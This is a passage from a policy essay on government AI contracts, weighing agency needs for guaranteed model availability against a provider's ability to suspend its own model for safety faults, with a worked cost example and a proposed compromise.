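A planned test could require few resources. An office could turn off every AI tool for a day, note which work stopped and ask how long it could have waited. This would give the office an estimate of *C* before anyone needed it. A day is too short to reveal every problem, since a backlog that is harmless after one day may be serious after a month, but the test would at least identify AI tools the office had forgotten it used.

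### Should a provider be able to stop its own model?

Some of the rules that help an agency switch providers also stop a provider from withdrawing its service. OMB wants the components needed to run an AI system to remain available "for as long as it may be necessary". GSA's March draft went further with its irrevocable licence. The draft let the government suspend use of a model but gave the vendor no matching right, even if the vendor had found the model unsafe. The closest it came to an exception was requiring only "reasonable effort" from the vendor to keep an old model running alongside its successor.

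The government has good reasons to want such terms. A company might withdraw a model because it has quarrelled with officials or would rather sell its computing power to someone else. Officials, not the company, have to answer for missed payments or a failed operation. The company may not know what its model is doing for the government at the time, especially on classified work, so a sudden stop could do more harm than the fault it was meant to contain. An agency that expects such stops will also avoid using AI where it would be most useful.

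A provider's case is that it sees how its model behaves for all its customers and in its own tests, so it may discover a fault months before any one agency does. It can also act much faster than a government customer, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training runs suggests. A provider that faces a penalty for stopping will want to be very sure first, and a fault may do most of its damage during that wait. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a provider must also consider that officials could treat its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

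The better choice depends on how bad the fault is. Take the agency that loses 0.2 units a day without a model and needs five days to move. If it stops using the model at once, it loses 1 unit. If the fault causes an expected harm of 0.05 units a day, letting the model run during the move causes 0.25 units of expected harm. If the fault is ten times as bad, letting it run causes 2.5 units. A fixed notice period is therefore wrong in one of these cases. The provider usually knows more about the harm from the fault, and the agency knows more about the harm from stopping, so they should talk first if there is time. A contract also has to settle who decides when there isn't.

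One possible compromise would let a provider suspend a model immediately for a safety fault it documents, but not over a disagreement about lawful uses. The provider would have to tell the agency at once and offer an earlier version if that one doesn't have the fault. OMB already encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version when a new one performs badly.

However, a fault is hard to distinguish from a disagreement. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds, but the Pentagon saw the objection as a supplier trying to dictate policy. An outside expert could examine the evidence of a fault after the suspension, but someone would still have to decide whether a model that works well for most tasks but is unsafe for one counts as "faulty".

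The conflict shrinks as switching gets faster. An agency that can move to another model in five days needs only five days of guaranteed service, which a provider could accept for all but the most dangerous faults. An agency that needs seven months to switch will want a seven-month guarantee.
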